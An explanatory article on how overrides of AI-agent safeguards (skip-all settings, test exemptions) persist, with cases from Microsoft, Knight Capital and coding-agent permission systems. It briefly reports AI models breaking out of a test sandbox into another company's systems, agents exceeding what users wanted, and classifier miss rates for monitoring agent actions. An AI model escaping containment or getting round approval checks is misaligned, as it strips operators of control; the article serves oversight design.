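# Emergency overrides and test exemptions in the oversight of AI agents

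## What overrides are and how they leak into ordinary use

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as reading logs, running commands, editing code and changing the settings of computer systems. Organisations that run agents use safeguards, which are measures that restrict, check or watch what an agent does. Examples include an approval step (where the agent must wait for permission), a filter that blocks certain requests, a monitor, and a sealed environment for tests. People sometimes override a safeguard, meaning they switch it off on purpose, to deal with an emergency or run a test. Some overrides stay in place after the emergency or test has ended.

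In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to maintain its servers. The agent may look at anything, but it needs an engineer's approval before it restarts or reconfigures a live service. One night the checkout fails. The agent proposes one fix after another, and each has to wait for approval. The engineer on call, who is also on the phone to the payment provider, turns on a skip-all setting, which lets the agent act without any approval step. Twenty minutes later the shop is working again, and the engineer writes up the outage but leaves the setting on. A month later it is still on. The agent has changed live systems every day since the outage without approval, and nobody has noticed because the changes have been good so far.

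The engineer's decision was defensible and perhaps right. The problem was that nobody was responsible for turning the setting off again, and no timer did it automatically.

### Two opposite meanings of the word

Laws and research papers on AI oversight often use "override" in a different sense, to mean a person overruling the AI. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people in charge can "disregard, override or reverse" an output and can halt the system with a stop button or something similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper also questions whether the article suits agents. The article assumes that a person can follow what the system is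 doing in real time and can stop or undo it, but agents may work faster than anyone can read and take steps that nobody can reverse.

Technical work uses "override" the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "interruptibility", meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning that it cannot tamper with. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places human override in a software layer separate from the agent, alongside policy checks and monitoring.

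The engineer at the online shop did the reverse by suspending a safeguard, which gave the agent more freedom and people less control. An override in this sense can also make the other kind harder. An approval step is one of the places where a person can overrule an agent, so whoever suspends it gives up that chance. The stop button still works, but somebody has to be watching to know when to press it. From here on, "override" means only a person's deliberate suspension of a safeguard.

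### Staged autonomy, and what an override does to it

How much an override changes depends on what the agent could do before. Many designs use staged autonomy, which gives an agent more freedom in steps and requires stricter approval for riskier actions and for live systems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a compact version for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. It sorts an agent's actions into four kinds: reading information, proposing a change, acting (changing something directly) and deleting. It sets a rule for each kind in three environments: development, where engineers try things out; staging, a rehearsal before release; and production, the live system.

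"Auto" means the agent acts on its own, "notify" means it acts and a person is told, "approval" means it waits for a person to approve, and "denied" means it cannot take the action at all. The arrows, which were not in the original table, show what changes when somebody turns on a skip-all setting.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | auto | auto | auto |
| Propose | auto | auto | auto (a person reviews and merges the change) |
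| Act | auto | notify | approval → auto |
| Delete | approval → auto | approval → auto | denied |

Three cells change, but the engineer in the example needed only one of them, direct action in production. The engineer also gave the agent the power to delete things in development and staging, which had nothing to do with the outage. A setting that covers everything is quick to use because nobody has to choose individual permissions, but for that reason it also grants more than the task needs.

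Deletion in production stays denied because a separate safeguard forbids it. Approvals happen at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The server that controls the whole cluster of machines enforces the ban on deleting live services, even if the agent gets round the gateway. Narasimha makes the two layers overlap on purpose, so somebody would have to suspend both to allow the deletion. The safeguard in the proposal row also holds, because a person still has to merge the change and the skip-all setting does not merge it for them.

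Some overrides do not appear in such a table. If an engineer switches off a monitor, all twelve cells stay the same, but the agent's permitted actions are no longer monitored. The table is also only one engineer's proposal for staging autonomy. Narasimha reports no measurements, so the table gives no evidence of how well the staging works.

In the same design, an ordinary approval covers one call to one tool with exactly the details the approver saw, and it expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. The skip-all setting covers every call for as long as it stays on, including calls nobody has thought of yet.

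An agent can also earn more freedom. *The Digital Apprentice*, a 2026 framework for training agents on the job, gives an agent autonomy separately for each skill. The agent cannot promote itself. After an initial period of observation, each further promotion requires evidence that the agent is competent at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. The system demotes the agent without human involvement when the quality of its work drops. An override can give an agent the same freedom as a promotion without any of these safeguards. The maintenance agent got its new powers because the checkout was down, which was not evidence that it could handle live systems well, and it would have kept those powers even after a run of bad changes.

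### Why people suspend safeguards

Systems need overrides because safeguards can break and lock out the people they protect. Microsoft's guidance on emergency administrator accounts lists some of the ways this can happen. A phone network can fail, so nobody receives the code they need to log in. The outside service that confirms people's identities can go down. The last person with full administrator rights can leave the company. If every administrator role needs someone's approval before it becomes active and no active approver is left, nobody can approve anything, including the appointment of an approver.

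For such moments, organisations prepare a break-glass override in advance. This emergency override is quick to use and meant to be conspicuous. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. *Design for Least Privilege*, by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes it as a mechanism that bypasses a system's authorisation checks completely.

AI agents also raise the question of who may use an emergency override. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which agents need a signed certificate for each change they make. The design reserves the emergency path for certified human operators and keeps its credentials away from the agents. An agent with those credentials could declare an emergency whenever a safeguard blocked its task.

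Its companion paper, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), objects to the complete bypass because going around the checks also loses the evidence of who did what, which an organisation needs to hold anyone to account. Emergency work should therefore pass through the same checks under tighter limits, with a narrow scope and short-lived certificates. This is good advice when the checks are running but are too slow or too strict. It helps less when the checks themselves have failed, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* cites such failures, including a network outage or lost contact with the service that cancels certificates, as a reason for having an emergency path. An organisation probably needs a faster route through its checks for most emergencies, as well as a complete bypass for the rare occasions when the checks fail.

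In other emergencies, the safeguards work as intended but hinder the repair. Approval takes time, as Narasimha concedes, and it tires the people who give it. During an outage, waiting a few minutes for each fix adds up. The safe everyday tools can also be too narrow for the job. Barrett and colleagues prefer small tools that each do one thing, since these are easy to restrict and log, but accept that engineers will sometimes need broad, flexible access to restore a system. That access leaves a poorer record, because a log entry that someone opened a session with full powers does not show what they did in it.

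Testers have a different reason to override a safeguard. It can hide what they are trying to measure. If a filter blocks every request for help with hacking, a test of a model's hacking ability mostly measures the filter. So testers grant a test exemption, an override that lets a test run. OpenAI (2026) did this when it tested its models' hacking skills, running them without the usual filters and relying on an isolated environment to contain them.

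The isolated environment was a compensating safeguard, meaning one that people rely on while another is suspended. The American standards institute NIST uses a similar term, *compensating controls*, and its definition requires the replacement to give "equivalent or comparable protection". That is a demanding standard for a test exemption, because a filter tries to stop dangerous attempts at the start, while an isolated environment lets them happen and has to contain them. The environment can replace the filter only if it can contain a model that is trying things the filter would have blocked.

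A forgotten override becomes standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone currently needs it. Security engineers try to keep standing access rare. In an example classification by Barrett and colleagues, nobody has permanent access to read the most sensitive data. Break-glass accounts, however, depend on it. Microsoft tells companies to make the emergency administrator role permanently active and to ensure that its credentials never expire, since an account that somebody must first activate may fail in an emergency. To compensate, the credentials are kept in fireproof safes and every login triggers an alert. The maintenance agent's access became standing access when the checkout recovered, but it had neither safeguard.

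### Three routes of leakage

An override made for a test or an emergency leaks when it keeps working in ordinary operation or takes effect on live systems. Leakage can happen in three ways: leftover, reach and habit.

The invented example shows the leftover route, in which an emergency or test ends and nobody removes the override or exemption it needed. Leftovers are hard to see because they cause no trouble until someone uses them. A real case began the same way. Microsoft (2024) reported that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard first got in through an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity at login.

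A test that reaches live systems, through authority over them or a connection to them, can do harm on its first day, while everyone involved still remembers why the safeguard is off. The usual rule against this appears in *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use. At its lowest level, an experimental agent runs only in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, with no access to production or sensitive data and no tools that change anything. In the OpenAI test, the sandbox failed to contain the models, and they broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

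Broad access can also start with the lack of a suitable place to test. Barrett and colleagues describe a firm that wants to study how people use its keyboard app. It has no proper test data, so it gives its analysts permission to read and write all the raw user data in production. Barrett and colleagues argue that people need to test and, without a decent place to do so, will "test in production" and bypass the controls.

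Something left over from testing can also have broad access. After first getting into Microsoft, the hackers found an old test application that was valuable because, as The Stack reported, it still had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment".

An incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a borderline case. In December 2025 an AWS tool that shows customers their costs was interrupted, and the Financial Times attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon disputes this and blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". By Amazon's account, nobody deliberately suspended a safeguard, so there was no override. The result still resembles reach, because the permissions extended further into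 live systems than people believed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The last way overrides leak into ordinary use is habit, which can happen without a forgotten setting or a stray connection. People use the exception so often that it becomes the normal way of working, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. Barrett and colleagues, who are experienced engineers, warn that break-glass use can become "an everyday occurrence" where reviews turn into rubber stamps, but they give no figures for how often this happens. Suppose the engineer at the online shop had turned the skip-all setting off that night, then used it again for the next outage and for a release that was running late, switching it off properly every time. An inspector looking for leftover settings would find nothing, though the agent might be working without approval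 for half of every week.

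## Finding leftover test accounts, settings and code

Searching for leftovers is the first job, because rules about granting new overrides don't affect the ones already in place. Microsoft had this problem with the test account that the Midnight Blizzard hackers used to get in. The company wrote afterwards that its policy would ensure a second login check if the same team set up the same test system today, but the old system still lacked one. The search misses overrides that people switch on and off every week.

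### Making an inventory

An inventory, for this purpose, is a list of everything that can suspend a safeguard or act without one. In an organisation that runs agents, it should cover:

- accounts belonging to people, agents and applications, including those set up for tests
- tokens, the digital keys that programs use in place of a password
- settings, such as a skip-all setting, a filter's list of exceptions or a muted monitor
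- dormant code, which nobody uses any more but which a setting or another program can still start

The work has five steps:

1. Read the items off the running systems, machine by machine. Documents and source code can be out of date.
2. For each item, record its owner, its purpose, the live systems it reaches, its last use and its end date.
3. Look for answers that clash, such as a test account that reaches live systems.
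4. Remove the item, or have a named person justify keeping it until a set date.
5. Repeat the search regularly, since people keep adding new items.

At the invented online shop, part of the inventory might look like this:

| Item | Owner | Purpose | Live systems it reaches | Last use | End date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-all setting on the maintenance agent | nobody | fixing the checkout | all servers | today | none | switch off |
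| Token for a traffic test | an engineer who has left | testing the site before a sale | payments | eight months ago | none | cancel |
| Emergency administrator account | head of operations | break-glass override | everything | never | none, yearly review | keep |
| Old code for bulk refunds | payments team | none since its replacement | customer accounts | two years ago | none | delete |

The date of last use is easy to misread. The skip-all setting is a problem because the agent used it today, and the emergency account should stay even though nobody has ever used it.

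Some software companies look instead at when somebody last changed a setting. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash does this for feature flags, also called feature toggles, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off while the software is running. DoorDash considers a flag stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it is not on a list of exceptions. A program searches for stale flags every day and opens a ticket for whoever created each one. Google similarly considers a flag stale when its value has not changed for a long time, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025).

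A rule like DoorDash's would find the shop's skip-all setting even though the agent uses it daily. Ninety days is much too long to let an agent change live systems without approval, though, so overrides need a shorter limit. The list of exceptions could protect the emergency account, but somebody has to review the list too, or people will use it to avoid tickets they don't want to deal with.

The owner column matters because someone has to remove each item. Limited evidence supports this: *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) cites an analysis of toggles from 100 software projects on GitHub, which found that having an owner was important for shortening a toggle's life. An end date helps the owner know when to act. Kubernetes developers sometimes add a comment to the switch naming the release in which someone should remove it. Automatic expiry would end the override even if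 nobody acted on such a reminder.

### The old test application at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard's intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft's security team detected it on 12 January 2024. In its first announcement, Microsoft (2024) identified the hackers as a Russian state-sponsored group. The hackers had accessed a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, including those of senior leaders and legal and cybersecurity staff, and taken some emails and attached documents. The investigation indicated that they were initially looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

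The intrusion depended on a leftover test account and a leftover test application. The account belonged to an old test tenant, which is a separate directory of accounts and applications in Microsoft's cloud. A break-in there would not necessarily have endangered anyone's email, but the application's elevated access connected the neglected test system to senior executives' mailboxes.

An inventory that asked which live systems the application could reach would have caught it, because it was meant for testing but had access to the corporate environment. Asking about its owner and last use might also have worked, but Microsoft did not say who was responsible for the application or when anyone had last needed it. For the account, the inventory would also have to note which standard safeguards were missing, in this case the second login check.

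What a search finds depends on where it starts. A test application that can read corporate email looks harmless in a list of a test tenant's contents, but it stands out in a list of everything that can read that email. Microsoft recommends the second approach to its customers, telling them to review which applications have broad access to mailboxes and to remove access that is no longer needed. It also tells them to look more closely at privileges held by an identity that is unknown, is no longer in use, or does not need them for its purpose.

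In an update that May, Microsoft (2024) reported removing more than 1.7 million systems with unused, aged or outdated configurations. Instead of relying on people to follow the policy on login checks, it now used software to enforce the second check automatically on more than a million of its tenants, including those for testing and demonstrations. By September it had eliminated 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). New test tenants now came with secure settings and a strict limit on their lifetime.

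By April 2025 Microsoft had removed another 550,000 tenants, and its *Securing our future* (2026) put the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million. The company concluded that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". The repeated finds fit that conclusion, although the totals do not separate new leftovers from old ones that the first search missed. The totals also do not show how much safer Microsoft became, because they count a dangerous application the same as a harmless one.

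### Knight Capital's unused code

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. People often describe the cause as an old test program that started running again. The main public record is a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

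Knight had an automated router that took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one part of the router, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer had received all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

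In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. Its developers reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new code. This would have been safe if the old code had been removed from every server, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg. The router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

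Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flag started it there as well, which made matters worse. Removing the new code was reasonable if it was at fault, but the engineers did not know what the flag would do without it.

The SEC's order describes Power Peg as a function that Knight had formerly used in its order router, with a counter for the shares that trades had delivered. That sounds like an ordinary trading feature, and the order never calls it a test program, so calling it one would require another source. Knight disabled the counter by accident while changing something else, so this was not an override either, which would require a decision to suspend a safeguard. The case belongs in an inventory of leftovers because the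 dormant code could reach a live market without the safeguard that once limited it.

The same order describes a real test leak that is much less well known. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its desks was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to incidents with narrow changes meant to prevent the exact same problem from happening again. Knight still had no way to test whether its other systems were relying on stale data.

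Knight's staff did inventory the firm's existing controls, and confirmed that they worked as intended, to comply with a new rule on market access. They did not consider how the router might malfunction, and later reviews did not look at unused code on the servers. Even an accurate list of safeguards can leave out the ways around them. Knight's was also incomplete, because the desk that had lost money on the test data did not appear in the firm's written description of its systems until July 2012, nine months after the loss.

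At any time in the nine years before the accident, three of the inventory's columns would have shown that Power Peg had no current purpose, was last used in 2003, and could send orders to the live market. In the final days, only a search of each server would have found it, because according to the plan it was already gone. The SEC thought that even a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

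### How long temporary switches last

Nine years is a long time for unused code to stay on a live server, but temporary switches often remain after they are no longer needed. The best figures come from studies of feature toggles. Most toggles control new product features rather than safeguards, so these studies offer only indirect evidence about overrides. They are still useful because developers add many toggles for a limited purpose, intend to remove them, and then have little reason to hurry.

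*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced every toggle in the main lists of two large open-source projects up to August 2025. Kubernetes added 603 toggles in eight and a half years and removed 448, with a median survival of 734 days. GitLab, a software development platform, added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038, with a median survival of 185 days. Both medians account for toggles that were still in place.

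The figure of 74% for toggles removed from Kubernetes is probably too high. Developers reformatted or reordered the list three times, and a program that counts added and deleted lines records such edits as toggles being added and removed. The totals seem to include these edits. Without them, the figure is about 60%.

In both Kubernetes and GitLab, the typical toggle lasted about six release cycles, although Kubernetes releases a new version roughly every quarter and GitLab every month. Preparing a release may prompt people to remove old toggles. If so, emergency overrides are more likely to stay in place, because no scheduled event after an outage prompts anyone to check the setting again.

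A few toggles look permanent. When the study ended, eight in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had lasted longer than any toggle the same project had removed. One Kubernetes toggle had been in its first trial stage since 2019. Tërnava argues that toggles are considerably less likely to be removed once they pass the age of the oldest one their project has removed. That may be right, but the data cannot really confirm it, because neither project had yet removed a toggle past that age.

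Smaller projects appear to do somewhat better. In *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (2021), Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues examined 12 Python projects and found that developers removed 75% of toggle components within 49 weeks. A component here is a place in the code that checks a toggle or acts on it, so one toggle can have several. Most of the 61 practitioners they surveyed said they removed toggles once the feature was stable, during regular audits or while reworking code. About 5% said they kept emergency off-switches for long periods or did not remove toggles at all. Only 7% of recipients answered the survey, and many respondents maintained toggle software, so they are probably more careful than average about removing toggles.

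Hoyos and colleagues also summarise a 2016 study of 35 Google Chrome releases, in which half of the toggles survived more than 12 releases. The number in use rose steadily, dipped once when Google ran a campaign to remove them, then kept rising. Having a management tool does not ensure that old toggles are removed. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) cites research in which everyone studied had a dedicated tool for toggles, yet cleaning up unused ones was the least common practice.

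After a year, about a quarter of the toggle components in the Python projects and more than half of the toggles in Kubernetes were still there. Comparable figures for overrides of AI safeguards do not seem to exist. People may remove overrides sooner than toggles because overrides are plainly risky, or later because a setting changed during an emergency may have no record, while a toggle usually has one in the code.

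### Separate credentials, start-up checks and deletion

An inventory finds leftovers but does not stop them from doing harm in the meantime. Organisations have three main remedies: they can give test and live systems separate credentials (accounts and tokens that work in only one of the two), block a live system from starting if it has test settings or test data, and delete what nobody uses. Each remedy deals with different leftovers. The entries below are inferences from the published accounts, and the last row covers the invented shop.

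| Leftover | Separate credentials | Check at start-up | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test application | would have stopped it | no effect | would have stopped it, if nobody still needed the application |
| Knight's test data, 2011 | no effect | would have stopped it, if the data carried a test label | would have stopped it, if done before Monday |
| Knight's unused code, 2012 | no effect | only if the check compared code versions | would have stopped it, if done on all eight servers |
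| The shop's skip-all setting | no effect | only at the next restart | no effect, because the setting is in use |

Separate credentials are the strongest protection against a test reaching live systems, because they do not depend on anyone remembering to clean up. A forgotten test account poses little risk if it gives no access to anything important. By July 2026, Microsoft had reached 98.7% on its measure of keeping credentials from crossing boundaries like the one between test and live systems, though at a company of that size the remaining 1.3% could still be a lot of credentials. OpenAI's test environment also had problems with old and shared credentials.

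Setting up and maintaining the separation requires a good inventory of tenants and central control over them, and Microsoft warns that it complicates administration at first. Testing also becomes harder when testers can no longer borrow live data and permissions, so an organization also needs to build and maintain the decent place to test that Barrett and colleagues call for. Separate credentials don't protect against leftovers already in the live system, such as Power Peg or the skip-all setting.

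A start-up check takes much less work. Before doing anything else, the program searches its settings and data for test labels and stops with an error if it finds one. After its loss in October 2011, Knight added a checklist item, but a checklist works only if somebody follows it properly on the day. An automatic check would have run on Monday morning whether or not anyone remembered the weekend's exercise.

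The check can find only what somebody has labelled. It also runs only when the program starts, and an agent may run for weeks. The engineer at the shop turned on skip-all while the agent was already working, so the check would have to run again every hour or so to catch such a change. The check can also cause an outage. If somebody puts a test label on a harmless setting, the check may stop the live system from restarting during an emergency, and the engineer on call will want an override for it.

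Kubernetes has a milder version of this for features that no longer need a toggle. In an example that Tërnava reproduces, developers locked a toggle to its default value in one release and scheduled its removal for three releases later. The old code stays for a while, but nobody can change the toggle. Knight could have used a similar lock in 2003, with little effort, to make Power Peg impossible to start.

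Deleting dormant code is the most thorough remedy, but it has usually been the most tedious. DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags, and its developers create about 2,300 more every month. In May 2026, 1,659 flags were stale. The company estimates that removing one by hand takes one to two hours, so clearing the backlog would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours, and more flags would go stale in the meantime.

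AI agents have made it far cheaper to remove leftover flags. Chandratre and Datar reviewed the 50 most recent flags that DoorDash's system of agents had tried to remove. Engineers accepted the result for 45, 31 at the first attempt and 14 after small revisions. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. At that rate the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus engineers' time to review the changes. The 50 were not a random sample of the backlog, so the real figure could be higher.

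The agents look up the flag's value on the live system, and an engineer confirms which value to keep before they change any code. The default written in the code can differ from the live value, so an agent that trusted the code could delete the branch that customers rely on and keep the abandoned one. Once the engineer has confirmed the value, the agents propose a change for people to review. This counts as proposing rather than acting in Narasimha's scheme of staged autonomy, which seems right for an agent that deletes things.

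In the five failures, the agents removed most of the dead code but missed one or two connected pieces spread across several files. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50 changes. Leaving some dead code behind is a smaller fault than removing the wrong code, although Power Peg was also an incomplete removal. Older tools have the same weakness. Google's engineers turned to AI partly because their rule-based program for cleaning up one programming language missed some cases.

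Dead code can be easy to overlook. In Google's Chromium browser, dead toggles covered an average of four lines of code, according to Rahman's *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns*. Rahman, Fei and colleagues (2025) have since built a tool that detects patterns of toggle use in source code, and tried it on ten open-source projects. Developers can also avoid the search by writing the change that removes a toggle when they add it, while the details are still fresh. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) found this advice in practitioners' writing but no example in company documents, so the practice may be rare. It would suit overrides well, since undoing a setting is usually simpler than removing code.

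Deletion can also remove a safeguard by mistake. Hoyos and colleagues found that 62% of the practitioners they surveyed used toggles as kill switches, which let them quickly turn off a feature that causes problems. A kill switch that nobody has touched for 90 days looks like a stale flag. If an agent or a hurried engineer deletes it, nobody will notice until they need to turn the feature off.

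## Designing approval steps that people do not switch off

The engineer at the online shop turned on the skip-all setting because the approval step was slowing down a repair. Turning the setting off restores the safeguard, but engineers will be tempted to use it again in the next outage. An organisation that wants fewer overrides has to examine how often the approval step interrupts people and whether they read what it shows them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer.

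### How coding agents ask for permission

Before certain actions, a coding agent stops and shows a prompt with the command it wants to run, and the user allows or refuses it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user picks a mode that sets which actions need a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
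| Manual | read files | sensitive work |
| Accept edits | read, edit files, run common file commands | code the user is checking anyway |
| Plan | read and explore, but not edit | looking around before a change |
| Auto | everything, subject to checks by a second model | long tasks |
| Don't ask | only what somebody approved in advance | scripts and automated jobs |
| Bypass permissions (skip-all) | nearly everything | isolated containers and virtual machines only |

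Until August 2026, sessions started in manual mode unless the user chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now normally start in auto mode. Administrators can choose another starting mode for their organisation and block auto mode or skip-all.

A session without prompts can still have safeguards. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode refuses any action that wasn't approved in advance, so it never prompts the user. Skip-all mode also avoids almost all prompts, but it does so by allowing almost everything.

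OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. In the usual set-up, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond those limits. A user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. A further option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended".

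Codex also had a policy of asking before every command that changed anything, even commands the sandbox already restricted. OpenAI retired that policy on 20 August 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Six days earlier, Claude Code had also begun to move away from asking about every action, by switching to auto mode.

Both companies do suggest skip-all where something else confines the agent. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine or a container (a sealed-off compartment on a computer), where the agent cannot damage the host machine. OpenAI suggests it inside containers that prevent Codex's own sandbox from working. The container is then the compensating safeguard, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything kept inside it, including login details, and therefore limits the advice to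 trusted projects. Neither company's advice covers the online shop, whose agent ran with skip-all on live servers.

Claude Code shows a warning the first time a user starts an interactive session with skip-all enabled. If the user accepts, the program saves the answer and does not show the warning in later sessions, though the status bar still shows that the mode is on.

### What usage data shows about attention

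Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, so a model classified them. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the agent most.

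Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, reporting on the same study, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their rate was nearly double that of new users, but they still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

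The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupted for these reasons were mostly steering the work. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures do not show that experienced users were catching dangerous actions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

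Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Others write rules that have almost the same effect as the skip-all setting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex let it run any command beginning with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command can do nearly anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with skip-all on. An inventory of overrides that lists only uses of the skip-all setting would miss all of these rules.

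A 97% approval rate may mean that people have stopped paying attention, as also happens with medication alerts in hospitals, but careful reviewers can have a high approval rate too. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and no others would approve 99.95% of prompts. The usage record can't be used to distinguish the two cases because it shows only which button somebody pressed.

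Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task. People clearly read many of these plans, but they may reject one because they would rather do the job another way. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of whether they would spot danger.

A controlled test by Anthropic came closer to measuring whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

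The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live shop. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. The exact percentage may not apply to ordinary work, but the fall during a session is a good reason to ask for approval less often.

### What a reader of prompts can catch

Suppose the shop's agent sends the engineer 100 prompts a day, and one in 2,000 is for a harmful action. Over 200 days the engineer gets 20,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful actions. Suppose also that the engineer catches 90% of the harmful actions they read about.

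| Prompts the engineer reads | Number read in 200 days | Harmful actions stopped, on average | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 20,000 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| One in ten | 2,000 | 0.9 of 10 | 9% |
| None | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The middle row assumes that the engineer picks prompts to read at random. On that assumption, Anthropic's testers performed like people who read about one prompt in seven. Someone who glances at everything and stops at whatever looks odd should do better, but even a skilled reader gives little protection if they rarely read the prompts.

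If the engineer reads every prompt, at ten seconds each, it takes about 56 hours over the 200 days to stop nine harmful actions, or roughly six hours for each. Six hours is little time to spend saving the customer database, but a lot to spend saving a file that has a backup.

An engineer who stops reading the approval prompts will probably not notice any difference at first. The chance of seeing no harmful prompt is about 78% over five days and still 37% over 20 days. Each week without one makes the prompts look less necessary, although the risk has not changed.

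### Letting a model screen the actions

Auto mode tries to keep a check on each risky action without asking a person about all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides:

1. Reading and searching go ahead, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, stop applying in this mode.
2. Edits to files in the project go ahead, because the user can review them afterwards.
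3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a second model that allows or blocks the action. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

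The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent attempts. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent). By default, it blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and the granting of permissions. It also stops the agent from launching another agent with skip-all on.

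Adding a second check after the classifier's quick decision means that it blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more of the actions it should block. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the quick decision alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

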